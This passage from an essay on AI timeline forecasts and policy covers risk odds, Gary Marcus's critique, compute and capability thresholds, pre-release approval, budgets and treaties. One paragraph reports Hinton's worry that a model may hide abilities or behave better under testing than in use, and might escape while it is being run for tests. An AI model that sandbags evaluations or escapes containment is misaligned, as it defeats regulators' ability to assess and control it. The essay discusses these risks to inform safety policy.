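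Both men describe how officials should reason, while the objection is a prediction about how they will. But their argument does make waiting harder to defend, because it lets people estimate the risk of waiting. On Kokotajlo's figures, a president who leaves AI to the next administration accepts a 28% chance that the next one will be too late. On Bengio's curve, the chance is 7%. Ord's own forecast gives a 10% chance that AI powerful enough to take over the world if it were misaligned will arrive within three years, and about a 20% chance within five. A government would have to explain why it accepts such odds for AI if it would not accept them for a dam or a reactor.

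The volcano comparison makes Ord's case look stronger than it is. The mayor knows what an eruption does and that moving people out of its way helps, whereas legislators disagree about whether AI is dangerous and which rules would make it safer. Ord's claim about waiting is also too strong, since much information arrives before the event. According to Forethought, the average forecast on Metaculus, a prediction website, fell from about 50 years until AGI to about 5 within a five-year period. An official who spent those years waiting would have learned a lot, but mostly that she had less time than she thought.

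Bengio's distinction doesn't tell an official which precaution to take. Some precautions do harm, as Hinton's advice about radiologists would have done. Several leaders in Dublin thought the danger was falling behind the United States and China, and the precaution was to build. The two men's argument is strongest for measures that cost little and would help whether AI came in 2028 or 2050, such as training inspectors or requiring companies to report accidents. It is weaker for measures like a long halt to AI development, where a mistake would be expensive.

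The few recorded cases don't show which end of a range officials generally prefer. Blumenthal used the near end, though it was not the convenient one.

### The case for near dates

Some scientists expect powerful AI soon, and giving only a wide range would conceal what the public most needs to know. Christiano sees perhaps a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if there is no slowdown. He could truthfully say "between 1 and 30 years", but a listener would not learn that he thinks the chance of it happening in the first year is that high.

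A forecast with a near date can also be tested sooner. In February 2025, Amodei wrote that AI systems resembling a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" would almost certainly arrive no later than 2030. Anyone can judge that claim in January 2031, more than twelve years before Bengio's range runs out. The early test is a risk for Amodei, but it benefits the public because, if he is wrong, governments will know to discount his next forecast while it still matters.

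In Menon and Zhang's survey about jobs, nearer dates did not increase support for policies. This weakens the argument that a near date should make the problem too urgent for a minister to leave to a successor.

Ord advises people who take long timelines seriously to be less willing to say things that would make their position look discredited if AI came late. This is sensible advice for titles and slogans, but taken further, it would lead scientists to keep quiet about short estimates they hold in order to protect their future standing. They can avoid that by giving the odds for both near and later dates, as Kokotajlo does. A single sentence such as "A 27% chance by 2028, even odds by 2030, and one in ten after 2050" can convey both the urgency and the doubt.

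### Gary Marcus's complaint

In *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus argues that forecasts of imminent AGI have done serious harm. He thinks people who wanted to slow AI down sped it up by announcing that it was about to change the world. Their warnings gave the AI companies free publicity, helped make them rich, and helped persuade the White House that language models were critical to the nation's survival. Marcus suggests this was perhaps part of why the US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, pressed Anthropic so hard to allow military uses that it had refused. He also argues that melodrama drew attention away from cybercrime, misinformation and fake pornography, and that after these false alarms the public may not believe warnings when real AGI approaches.

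Marcus's case that the warnings influenced investors is plausible but unproven. Kennedy describes people rushing to buy Anthropic's shares in November 2026 despite Amodei's warnings that AI could wipe out humanity. They may have taken "powerful enough to kill everyone" as a reason to buy, or they may simply have expected profits. It is even harder to separate the warnings' effect on the White House from that of the companies' own promises. In Amodei's case it is nearly impossible, because he both warns about AI and sells it.

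Marcus's technical argument has held up poorly. In 2025 he wrote that timelines of two to three years didn't "pass the sniff test", and listed failures at counting letters, playing chess by the rules and reasoning. He also saw no evidence that AI could outcompete human scientists, but the mathematical results that Christiano cited in November 2026 are evidence of that kind. His complaint about how the forecasts affected politics could still be right, since an accurate forecast can have bad effects.

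A dispute in Washington bears out part of that complaint. OpenAI's GPT-5 disappointed many users in August 2025, and two of President Trump's advisers used the disappointment against people who had warned about AI. David Sacks declared that "the Doomer narratives were wrong", and Sriram Krishnan called the idea of imminent AGI harmful and "effectively proven wrong", as quoted in Obsolete's *The Doomers Feel Undeterred*. Neither the year in the title of *AI 2027* nor the start of Hinton's or Bengio's range had arrived. Opponents evidently will declare a date missed before it has passed. A range of 5 to 20 years gives some protection here, because it would lead people to expect a disappointing product in year 2.

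Several of the people Sacks criticised replied that their case had never depended on a near date. Russell told the interviewer that it "isn't about imminence". Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, thought that even if AGI were possible only within the next 30 years, a lot of people should be working on it. Marcus agrees with them more than his title suggests. He wants society to work much harder on AI safety, and says even 10 to 20 years is "not a lot". That is close to the later part of Hinton's range. Although Marcus and Hinton disagree about how soon the danger could come, neither has a reason to delay work on safety.

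### Rules that need no date

Governments can avoid some of this argument by writing rules that impose a duty on anyone who crosses a measurable threshold, whenever that happens. The EU's AI Act already has such a rule. If a developer uses more than 10^25 arithmetic operations to train a general-purpose model, the law presumes that the model could pose a risk to society as a whole. The developer must then notify the Commission, test the model, reduce its risks and report serious incidents. Legislators did not have to agree on when such models would become dangerous.

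The amount of computing used to train a model is easy to count, but it doesn't measure what the model can do. Better training methods can produce the same abilities with fewer operations, which would leave a dangerous model below the threshold. A rule based on capability avoids this by testing what the model can do, such as whether it can break into a well-defended network. Kennedy reports that Hinton and others don't want developers to cross one such capability threshold, recursive self-improvement, without enough regulation and safety systems in place.

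When a duty applies only once AI reaches a set capability, the late end of a range also becomes a weaker reason to oppose it. A legislator who sincerely believes that such AI is 25 years away should expect the duty to have no application for 25 years and to place little burden on anyone in the meantime. She can vote for it alongside a colleague who expects it to apply in 2028. If she still objects, she probably objects to the rule and not to the timeline.

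Requiring approval before release is another rule that doesn't depend on a forecast. Hinton backed it in an October 2026 interview, after the idea came up at a closed briefing for US senators. As 虎嗅网 describes it, independent assessors would check the developer's evidence that a model was safe. Companies now tend to release a model first and deal with problems afterwards. Hinton wasn't asking for a halt, and compared regulation to a car's steering wheel more than its brakes. The briefing had made him slightly more optimistic about politicians, though he noted that senators who attend such meetings are already more worried than the rest.

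In the same interview, Hinton raised difficulties that affect his own proposal. A model may hide abilities, or behave better in a test than in use, and so pass when it should fail. A model does nothing while it is stored in a file, but a company has to run it to test it, and a sufficiently capable one might escape then. Approval just before release would come too late to prevent that. It would also miss a model a company never sells and uses only to develop the next one. To cover recursive self-improvement, the check would have to come before internal use.

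Regulators would also have to measure often enough. Suppose a law had set a 10% threshold for the share of research work that AI does with only light supervision, and had required a report each January. Anthropic's share passed 10% between March and August 2026, but the company would not have had to tell the regulator until January 2027.

### Where a date still matters

Before any threshold can take effect, somebody has to build the testing laboratories, hire the inspectors and pass the law. Hinton gave politicians a year or two for these preparations. A rule can work without a date for AI's arrival only if it is ready before AI arrives.

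The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, and it entered into force three years and four months later, in August 2024. If the leaders ask for a new law in February 2027 and it takes as long, it will enter into force in about June 2030. On the curve for Bengio's range, the chance of human-level AI by then is about 18%, and Kokotajlo's median falls in the same year. Leaders who accept either forecast would have reason to use a faster procedure, or to strengthen the existing Act instead of proposing a new one.

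Budgets commit governments for longer. The EU's next one runs from 2028 to 2034. Stanciuc reported that disputes between member states over its competitiveness spending are holding up the gigafactories. Bengio's curve gives about a 60% chance that human-level AI arrives during those seven years, while the Forecasting Research Institute's median figures put the chance well below 20%. Officials who accept the first forecast should keep a large reserve that they can redirect partway through. Those who accept the second could reasonably plan AI spending much as they plan for roads. Officials can't write the budget without choosing some timeline, even if they never state it.

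Treaties also need dates, because governments must agree when obligations begin and when to review them. Members of the Paris Agreement take stock of progress every five years, which suits a problem that develops over decades. If an AI treaty copied that schedule and entered into force in 2030, its first review would come in 2035, after half the years in Bengio's range had passed. A treaty could instead schedule reviews at short, fixed intervals and add an extra one whenever a model crosses an agreed threshold.

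Whether some policies help or hurt depends on when transformative AI arrives. The United States, for example, restricts exports of advanced chips to China. If transformative AI comes soon, the controls may keep China behind at the decisive moment. If it comes in 2035, Ord argues, they may have backfired by giving China 13 years and a strong motive to build its own chip industry. By his account, White House officials considered this danger when they drafted the controls but were focused on shorter timelines. If he is right, their focus on the near end of the range shaped a major policy.
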